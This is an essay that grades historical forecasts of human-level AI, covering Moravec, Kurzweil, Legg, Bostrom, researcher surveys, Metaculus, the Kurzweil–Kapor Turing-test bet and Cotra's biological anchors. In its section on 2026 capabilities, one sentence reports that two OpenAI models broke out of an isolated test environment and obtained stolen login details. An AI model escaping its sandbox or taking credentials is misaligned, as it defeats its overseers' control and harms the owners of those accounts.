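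The first three of Bostrom's four postscripts to the paper dealt mainly with hardware. By the third, in 2005, the fastest supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate for the brain, but Bostrom noted that "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence" seemed to have occurred. This didn't refute his forecast, because he had allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines of that speed and had guessed that neuroscience would not be ready until 2012. It did show that reaching the brain estimate had no visible effect on AI by itself.

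Bostrom's fourth postscript, from 2008, matters most for judging his forecast. In it he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, which he presented as a clarification and not a change of mind. He explained that he had chosen the phrase "the case for" deliberately, and that someone could also make a case against. This makes his forecast hard to fault. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, he argued for it when few academics did, and if it doesn't, he had said that this was more likely. But he gave no date by which he expected superintelligence to be more likely than not.

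### Legg's distribution

Only Legg, of the group, described his uncertainty in enough detail to calculate with. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for the previous ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. His mean was later, at 2028, because of the probability he gave to the 2030s. He also predicted that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does".

At the end of 2011, he described the distribution as log-normal, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards later dates, and assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would interfere. A log-normal curve that starts at the end of 2011, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028 has its midpoint at the end of 2026. His distribution therefore gave about an even chance that human-level AI would exist by now, so its absence is only weak evidence against his forecast.

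The same curve gives a chance of about 8% that human-level AI arrives after 2036, and less than 1% that it arrives after 2050. Legg was less sure in a 2011 interview, putting the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts have about the same median, but the interview's chance of arrival after 2050 is more than ten times the curve's. Carl Shulman had told Legg that the curve's 90% range was too narrow.

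He also expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by 2019. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems it had not seen before. By the end of 2019, researchers had built systems that learned each ability separately, but nobody had combined them. The closest match was Gato, which Legg's company, DeepMind, presented in May 2022. Gato was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. Legg's prediction was therefore about two and a half years too early, or slightly more if hearing is essential.

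In the 2011 interview, Legg also said that one sign that human-level AI was near would be a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and heard, and transfer what it had understood from one game to another. In 2015, DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image. It learned each game from scratch, so it met the first part of Legg's condition but not the second.

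In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He has held roughly the same AGI forecast for more than two decades, and in that time most AI researchers have gone from considering it eccentric to considering it an ordinary view.

### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes chapters with many predictions about life in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organized volunteers to grade these predictions on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

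Armstrong (2013) reported the results for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil*. Nine volunteers he recruited graded the 172 predictions between them, and a second group volunteered through the site Youtopia. For 2019, he split the text into 105 statements. Forty-six people signed up to grade them, and 34 returned a total of 3,078 judgments. Twenty-four of them graded every statement.

| Grades | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
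|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 predictions, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 predictions, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2009 predictions, Kurzweil's own count | 86% (127 of 147) | not used | 14% |
| 2019 predictions, Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The grades depend heavily on who gives them. Before he recruited anyone, Armstrong picked ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and judged that five were at least partly true, counting anything that had happened by the end of 2011. A reader who graded the same ten but required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's score at 10% to 20%. One prediction was that wireless links would replace the cables between the parts of a computer. Armstrong called it weakly true because wireless parts were spreading, and the reader called it false because most mice, printers and displays still had cables.

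The results also depend on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would carry long-distance traffic by 2009 while local roads stayed conventional. The first part was wrong, and the second counted as a separate, correct prediction, although it was hardly a prediction.

Even so, the fall from 42% to 24% between the two sets is too large to blame on the graders. The volunteers graded half of the 2019 statements plainly false. They were unanimous on five, all of them false and most about virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely show three-dimensional images of the speaker. The best-graded statement was that a human underclass would still exist. A more impressive success was the prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost everything they did.

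Some readers argued that Kurzweil was right about the direction and wrong only about the speed. One of them gave a 15% chance that his predictions for 2019 would be mostly true in 2029, ten years late, and a 25% chance that they would be mostly true in 2039, twice as long after 1999 as he expected. If AI also took twice as long, his 1999 forecast of about 2020 would become 2041, and his 2005 forecast of 2029 would become 2053. Armstrong expected no such pattern, and thought that some predictions would turn out right, some premature and some wrong.

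Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place at a distance. Both predictions came true in 2020, at least for a time, mainly because of the pandemic and with tools that had existed for years.

These grades are weak evidence about his AI date, because most of the statements concern clothes, displays, schools and medicine, and few concern machine intelligence. Another reader, who had graded the 2009 predictions and skimmed the 2019 ones, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. The judgment about hardware fits his record on hardware prices. On the software side, for example, speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for everyday use only a few years before 2019, and the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect it. On this evidence, his statements about AI deserve more trust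 than his statements about nanotubes, but he made too few statements about AI to calculate a success rate.

### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's 2029 date has the clearest test, because he bet money on it. In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser will pay for a $20,000 gift to the winner's chosen charity. Kapor mainly argued that people understand the world through bodies and feelings, so a good judge would recognize a machine without them.

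They wrote detailed rules, because the test in Turing's 1950 paper leaves a lot open:

1. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, the computer and three people, without knowing which is which.
2. Each interview lasts two hours, so the judges spend 24 hours on interviews in total.
3. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

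The last rule makes the test harder than it looks. If judges could not tell the computer from the people, they would rank it at random. It would then meet the rule only 9 times in 16 (about 56%), so a perfect imitator could fail a single sitting by chance.

AI systems have already passed easier versions of the test. In 1950, Turing predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, and then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young character. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the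 time.

If each of Kapor's judges had a 73% chance of taking the computer for a person, it would convince at least two of the three about 82% of the time. But the judges in the bet have two hours rather than five minutes, and they may know which questions expose a machine. That is enough time to teach a candidate a new game and watch it learn, or to check whether a life story stays consistent.

The experiment also shows that passing the test is only loosely related to intelligence, since GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time without instructions to play a character. Machines often fail because they are too fast, too polite or too well informed, so a developer who wants one to pass has to hide some of its abilities. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the test, but under conditions that knowledgeable observers would not accept. The first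 such report came in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had convinced a third of its judges that it was human.

Moravec already considers the test passed. According to Infobae, he joked to Kagan-Kans that nobody would have expected it to happen overnight with the "silly ideas" of Geoffrey Hinton. In the 1980s, Hinton worked on neural networks a few metres from Moravec's office at Carnegie Mellon, and Moravec thought the approach was a dead end.

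By the rules of the bet, neither man has won, and Kurzweil has three years left. He kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The language models of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so his chances look better than Kapor's. If a model passed the test, Kurzweil would win, but this would not settle whether human-level AI exists, since a two-hour conversation covers few of the things people do at work.

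### How close AI is in October 2026

In 2023, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition that makes the question easier to answer. It grades AI systems by how many people they outperform. To reach the "competent" level of general AI, a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, as "emerging". Because physical tasks don't count, a system could meet Legg's standard without meeting Moravec's.

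Today's systems are far more capable than those of 2023. They write most kinds of text and code well, solve difficult mathematical problems, and can work on a task for hours. They can also pursue a goal through steps that nobody laid out. Infobae reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of an isolated test environment, found a weakness in the network and obtained stolen login details. Breaking into computers takes people years to learn, and it was well beyond the chatbots of 2023.

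The case against calling this human level is that the abilities are uneven. Companies still need people to choose goals, notice when a system has misunderstood the task, and check the result. No AI system has done all of a varied professional job for months without supervision, as an ordinary new employee does after some training. The gap is wider if physical skills count, as they did for Moravec.

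Measurements don't resolve the disagreement, because few include a reference point for general human ability. Epoch AI's capability index, for example, compares models with one another on a shared scale. Extending its trend gives a score for 2028, but nobody knows which score corresponds to a person. The early forecasters estimated the brain's computing power, which gave them a hardware target, but they had no measure of how much ability a given amount of hardware would produce.

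Some researchers think AI has already crossed the threshold. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argued that the leading language models were already general intelligences, although flawed ones. They compared them to the first general-purpose computers, which were slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. On that view, Legg was right about both the date and the sceptics. But the comparison establishes only that the models are general, and all the forecasters except Turing were trying to predict when machines would match people.

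Human-level AI, defined for these forecasts as AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, has not arrived. The remaining gap is now small enough that reasonable people disagree about whether it exists, which was not true of any system when Legg wrote in 2009.

### The ranking if human-level AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050

The table shows how far off each forecast would be. "Early" means the forecaster expected human-level AI before it came. For Vinge and Bostrom, the figures are measured from the last year of the period each gave, and they are minimums because both predicted something beyond human level.

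| Forecast | Date used | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 2028 | exact | 7 years early | 22 years early |
| Vinge, 1993 | by 2030 | right if it surpasses people by 2030 | at least 5 years early | at least 20 years early |
| Moravec, 1995 and 1999 | 2040 | 12 years late | 5 years late | 10 years early |
| Bostrom, 1998 | by 2033 | right if superintelligence follows by 2033 | at least 2 years early | at least 17 years early |
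| Moravec, 1998 | about 2048 | 20 years late | 13 years late | 2 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | about 2020 | 8 years early | 15 years early | 30 years early |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | 1 year late | 6 years early | 21 years early |
| Legg, 2009 | mean 2028 | exact | 7 years early | 22 years early |

If human-level AI arrived in 2028, that would favour the forecasts made by Legg, by Kurzweil in 2005 and by Moravec in his book. Moravec's would be the most remarkable, because he made it 40 years ahead, when AI programs ran on computers about as powerful as an insect's brain. Kurzweil made his 23 years ahead, and Legg 19.

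If human-level AI arrived in 2035, every forecast in the table except those Kurzweil made in 1999 and Moravec made in 1998 would be within about seven years of the right date. How far ahead each forecast looked would then matter more than the size of its miss. Moravec's 1988 forecast would be seven years out after 47 years, an error of 15%. For Legg, the same seven years would be 27% of the time between his forecast and the event. A date that late would also count against his probabilities, since his log-normal curve gave it only about one chance in eight.

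If human-level AI arrived in 2050, Moravec's 1998 paper would be nearly exact, and the forecasts that look best today would be about 20 years early. Legg's log-normal curve would look badly overconfident, although his 2011 interview allowed a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050. Bostrom's probability estimate would look good, because he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below half.

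Moravec would have the best date, or one close to it, in all three cases, but only because he gave several dates spread over 20 years. His 1988 forecast would be his closest if human-level AI arrives before 2034, and the one in his 1998 paper would be his closest if it arrives after 2044. A fairer rule is to count only his last forecast, the 2040 date in *Robot*. By that rule, he would do worse than both Legg's forecast and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast if AI arrives in 2028, and better than both if it arrives in 2035 or 2050.

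The definition of human-level AI can affect the result as much as the choice of forecast. If AI matched people at all desk work in 2028 but robots did not match human hands until 2040, Legg's mean would be exact. The date Moravec gave in 1988, which included perception and movement, would be 12 years early, and his 2040 date would be exact.

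## How forecasts based on judgment did

People who dated human-level AI by judgment have been wrong in both directions. The founders of AI research expected it decades too early. The machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave a date of 2061 in 2016 and an earlier one in every survey since. Their latest date is 2042, within two years of the one Moravec gave in the 1990s. The compute-centric forecasters therefore look far-sighted by comparison, but there were very few of them and they were not independent.

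### The pioneers

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually quote it from a 1965 book, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, traced it to a 1960 text. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. This argument is only partly convincing, because comparative advantage determines which jobs employers leave to people, and Simon still thought machines would be technically able to do all of them by about 1980.

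Marvin Minsky of MIT is a clearer case of later writers exaggerating the hype of that period. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The journalist also claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky's published forecasts were vaguer. In 1961 he thought machines might surpass people "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016), and in 1967 he thought researchers would substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation.

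In 1959, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put its arrival between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate 16 years later, to 1994, plus or minus ten years. Even 2004, the latest year in that range, was too early.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous ones. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The median answer, between 1992 and 2022, was too early, but the largest group correctly expected it after 2022.

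Several well-informed people also doubted the optimists at the time without naming a date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of the day in a report that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI papers gave no timetable. Optimists had more reason to publish a date, so the record probably makes the early field look more optimistic than it was.

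After about 1973, few experts publicly discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. In the collection he studied, Muehlhauser counted only three forecasts by individuals published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain, so there are almost no judgment-based forecasts from those two decades to compare them with. AI researchers had learned not to give dates, but the hardware trend gave Moravec and Waltz a reason to do so.

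### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

The best-known study of old forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

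Experts' dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. But 34 of the 95 dates, or 36%, fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and most of those had also put AI about that far away. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, a date close enough to interest people but too far off to embarrass the forecaster soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI shortly before their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

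Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts, since 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Other writers often repeated this result, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date. Its 62 "expert authority" entries covered both experts who gave no argument and non-experts who relied on experts. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

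Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the author's occupation. He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do differ:

| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed it was near.

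### Surveys of researchers

Unlike a collection of published forecasts, a survey also includes people who would never have published a date. Three small surveys between 2009 and 2013 gave dates from 2040 to 2050. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI, who typically expected a machine to pass the Turing test by about 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed 35 people at an Oxford conference in 2011 and got a median date of 2050.

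In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies, with a median of 2040. Among the 29 replies from the most-cited AI researchers, the median was 2050. Bostrom helped run two of the three surveys, so they are not independent of the forecasts based on computing power.

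AI Impacts has carried out the largest series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* describes the 2016 survey, in which 352 of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences replied. The organizers asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%. They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation.

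| Asked in | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 figures and gives the 2022 date for every task as 2060. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, when they were 21 months old. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organizers do not know why the dates from the two questions are still 56 years apart.

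An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be about the same. They differ by half a century, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording. The direction of change in each column is thus better evidence than the year itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute has questioned both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on ordinary political and economic questions. In its 2022 tournament, 169 participants spent several months debating long-term risks. The median superforecaster gave a chance of about one in five that Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed, and about three in four that he would do so by 2100.

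The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. At its launch, the average expert put the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 at 23% and of slow progress at 28%, according to *Introducing LEAP*, although a commenter there argued that the summary misreported the answers. The experts disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of them thought an AI had at least an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*.

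*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the median expert's chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. If AGI comes by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The paper's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A few sceptics have named much later dates. In 2012 Robin Hanson described asking about a dozen AI researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. The usual answer was 5% to 10%, which at a constant pace means two to four centuries to reach human level. That extrapolation assumed progress would stay as slow as his respondents remembered it, but language and image recognition have since advanced far more in ten years than that pace allows. In Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*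 (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the date as 2200. Nobody will be able to check that forecast for a long time.

### Which way the dates moved

Until human-level AI exists, nobody can say which group's dates were closer, but revisions to the dates give some indirect evidence. A forecaster who has used all the available evidence should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the original date was badly off.

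The pioneers moved their forecasts later, as Good did. Machine-learning researchers have moved theirs earlier in all three revisions, by 19 years in total. Over those eight years, the time they expected until human-level AI fell from 45 years to 18.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users compete to predict events accurately, moved more erratically. According to the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, users first expected a fairly modest form of general AI in 2055. They changed this to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, later added about 15 years, and moved the date earlier again in April 2022. By July 2026 they expected the modest form in 2028 and a more demanding version in 2032.

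The institute's superforecasters have probably moved their forecasts earlier as well. Their 2026 median of 2047 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. If they still thought AGI by 2100 was 75% likely, that median would imply a chance of nearly 40% by 2047, about double the chance they gave in 2022 for AGI by 2050. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough.

The compute-centric forecasters mostly moved their dates later or kept them the same. Moravec's date slipped by at least 12 years after 1988, and Kurzweil's by about nine between his two books. Since then, Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and Legg has barely changed his mean of 2028, while the researchers' dates have moved closer to theirs. This pattern of revisions favours Kurzweil's second date and Legg's. It is less clearly a success for the method, because Moravec had the most developed version of it and abandoned the date that now looks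 best. Legg and Kurzweil also had public reputations tied to their dates, and Kurzweil had a bet, so stubbornness may partly explain why they changed so little.

### Nearer milestones

The 2016 survey included 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Alexander graded the forecasts in mid-2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The forecast was exactly right for an AI that could write a good high-school history essay, which respondents had expected in 2023.

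The 2022 survey repeated the questions, but its forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came early and none late, and eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it had met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers also predicted that AI would first win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019.

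The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI achieved, but people were still better at it in mid-2023.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years from now that sounds reasonable, rather than a calendar year. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying on the same date and staying the same number of years away. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because AI reached the medium-hard tasks after about as many years as people usually name. The forecast date for machines that can do everything moved two years earlier between the same surveys, even though the dates for easier tasks moved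 later.

A forecast about mathematics has since proved further off. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. By 2022 they expected this in 2027. The start-up Axiom reported that its system had solved all twelve problems from the December 2025 contest.

The participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI in mathematics. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

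Unlike the surveyed researchers, forecasters who relied on computing power usually expected progress too early. Volunteers judged only 24% of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 at least weakly true, and Legg expected his "proto-AGI" about two and a half years too soon. If each group's forecasts of human-level AI are wrong in the same direction as its nearer-term predictions, human-level AI will arrive later than Kurzweil and Legg expected and earlier than the surveyed researchers did. But few of Kurzweil's statements concern AI, and Legg made only one clear near-term prediction, so the evidence about these forecasters is thin.

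### Whether the two groups converged

In 2016, the researchers' forecast was 2061, 32 years later than Kurzweil's 2029. By the end of 2024 it had moved to 2042, 13 years later than Kurzweil's and close to Moravec's 2040. Metaculus users have moved their forecast to the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave, while the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is still about twenty years later.

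The researchers' forecasts changed most, by 12 years, between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT showed millions of people what a language model could do. The brain estimates did not cause the change. The Metaculus revision of April 2022 is more interesting, because it followed a demonstration of what more computing power could do. Google had just described PaLM, a language model that used much the same technique as GPT-3 but far more training compute. Its performance improved roughly as expected from earlier measurements. One user wrote that Google could now turn money into smarter AI almost automatically.

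This supports the compute-centric forecasters' general belief that more computing power would produce more capable AI, but not their particular calculation. The Metaculus users were reacting to the amount of computation used in training, which the hardware dates left out, and none of the comments Alexander quotes mentions the brain.

Agreement between the groups is not strong evidence that either is right, since Simon, Minsky and Good agreed in the 1960s and were wrong. Part of the gap between the groups comes from different definitions. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a higher standard than Kurzweil's Turing test. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 for "most human professions", and a stricter question would probably have produced a later year.

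### Who the forecasters were

The comparison rests on very few people. Of the five main compute-centric forecasters, Vinge and Legg chose their years by judgment, which leaves Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom. Bostrom took his lower brain estimate from Moravec, and Kurzweil knew Moravec's work well, so their three similar dates are little more evidence than one date would be.

Muehlhauser found the same problem in the wider collection of forecasts. He sorted 65 of them, from an edited version of the MIRI data, and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen came from what he calls a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" that formed in the 1990s. Its members discussed transhumanism and the singularity on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, or were in regular contact with people who did. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist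 Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, including one with Legg. (For the remainder, Muehlhauser's page gives 29, which would make 75. The correct number must be 19.)

The people who gathered the data belonged to the same circle. MIRI's contractors searched for the forecasts, and its co-founder Yudkowsky had been active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser thought searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he came across several forecasts that the collection had missed.

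Failed forecasts are also easy to leave out. A table of compute-centric forecasts that starts with *Mind Children* omits Moravec's ten-year forecast of the 1970s. Good's 1962 forecast could also be included. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one as intelligent as a baby at many times the expense, and he put the total cost at about $500 million. He didn't use a hardware trend, but he scaled up from a small brain by cost, which is close to Moravec's reasoning. Including his forecast would add a date of 1978 to the record.

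Selection also affects the judgment-based forecasts, though often in the opposite direction. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018 and found that the choice of conference affected every forecast. Those at the meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the organizers sample from. Only about 10% of the people the organizers contacted in 2024 replied. If company researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, the 2042 date is later than a representative sample would give.

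The compute-centric forecasters may have chosen both their method and their dates because they were enthusiastic about AI, and this is the hardest problem to rule out. People who already expect AI within a lifetime have more reason to count synapses than sceptics do. Grace's correction of the 2012 study provides a little evidence on this. The column that Armstrong and Sotala misread separated forecasts based on authority alone from forecasts with some stated basis, and both groups predicted AI about equally far ahead. Kurzweil and Moravec appear in both groups. Grace remarked that Kurzweil's date hardly changes whether or not he mentions hardware. This could be because he did the calculation once and remembered the answer, or because he chose the date first.

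## A later test: the biological anchors model of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added to the old method what Moravec and the others had left out. She still based her estimate of the computation AI needs on the brain, but she estimated the compute needed to train an AI instead of the compute needed to run it. She also forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress separately. Her median date was about 2052, later than any date that Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg had given. Data since 2020 suggest that her date was too late, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would improve much more slowly than they did.

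### How the model works

Cotra forecast "transformative AI" rather than human-level AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said she meant AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Her date is the year somebody could afford to train such a system, which she used as a stand-in for the year it exists. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that building the system and putting it to work could take up to four more years.

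The calculation compares two quantities for each year:

compute needed = compute needed with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020

compute affordable = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

The forecast date is the first year in which the needed compute becomes affordable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* calls estimating the needed compute the trickier half of the problem. Cotra made six guesses at it, each based on a comparison with biology, and called them anchors. Three anchors assume a neural network about as large as the brain and differ in the "horizon", the length of the tasks the network is trained on. A language model's horizon is about one second of a person's time.

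| Anchor | What training the AI has to match | Median compute needed with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while a person grows up | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network practising tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network practising tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 |
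| Long horizon | A brain-sized network practising tasks of years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all too low. The anchors' medians cover 13 powers of ten, while the early forecasters' brain estimates covered four.

The lifetime anchor is closest to the old method. A person reaches the age of 30 after about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, this gives

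10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second would give a lifetime total of 10^23 FLOP, and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 would give 2 × 10^25. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the total based on Moravec's estimate. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the total based on Carlsmith's estimate. Neither model is human-level AI, so a lifetime of brain computation was not enough with the algorithms of the time.

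Cotra's median for this anchor is ten thousand times the simple product. According to a summary by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, one reason to raise the figure is that the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

### The date and its revision

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" because she had concentrated on the structure of the model. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* includes her conservative version, with a median of 2090, and her aggressive one, with a median of 2040.

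Two years later, Cotra published new dates in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). They are her overall judgment and not a new run of the model:

| Probability of transformative AI | Her view in 2020 | Her view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her most important change was to the target. In 2020 she had imagined an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research. If AI researchers were ten years away from a system that could do science, and AI tools made them ten times faster, the remaining work would take one year. Her main reason for expecting long horizons had been that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as quickly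 as people do, and she had come to doubt this too.

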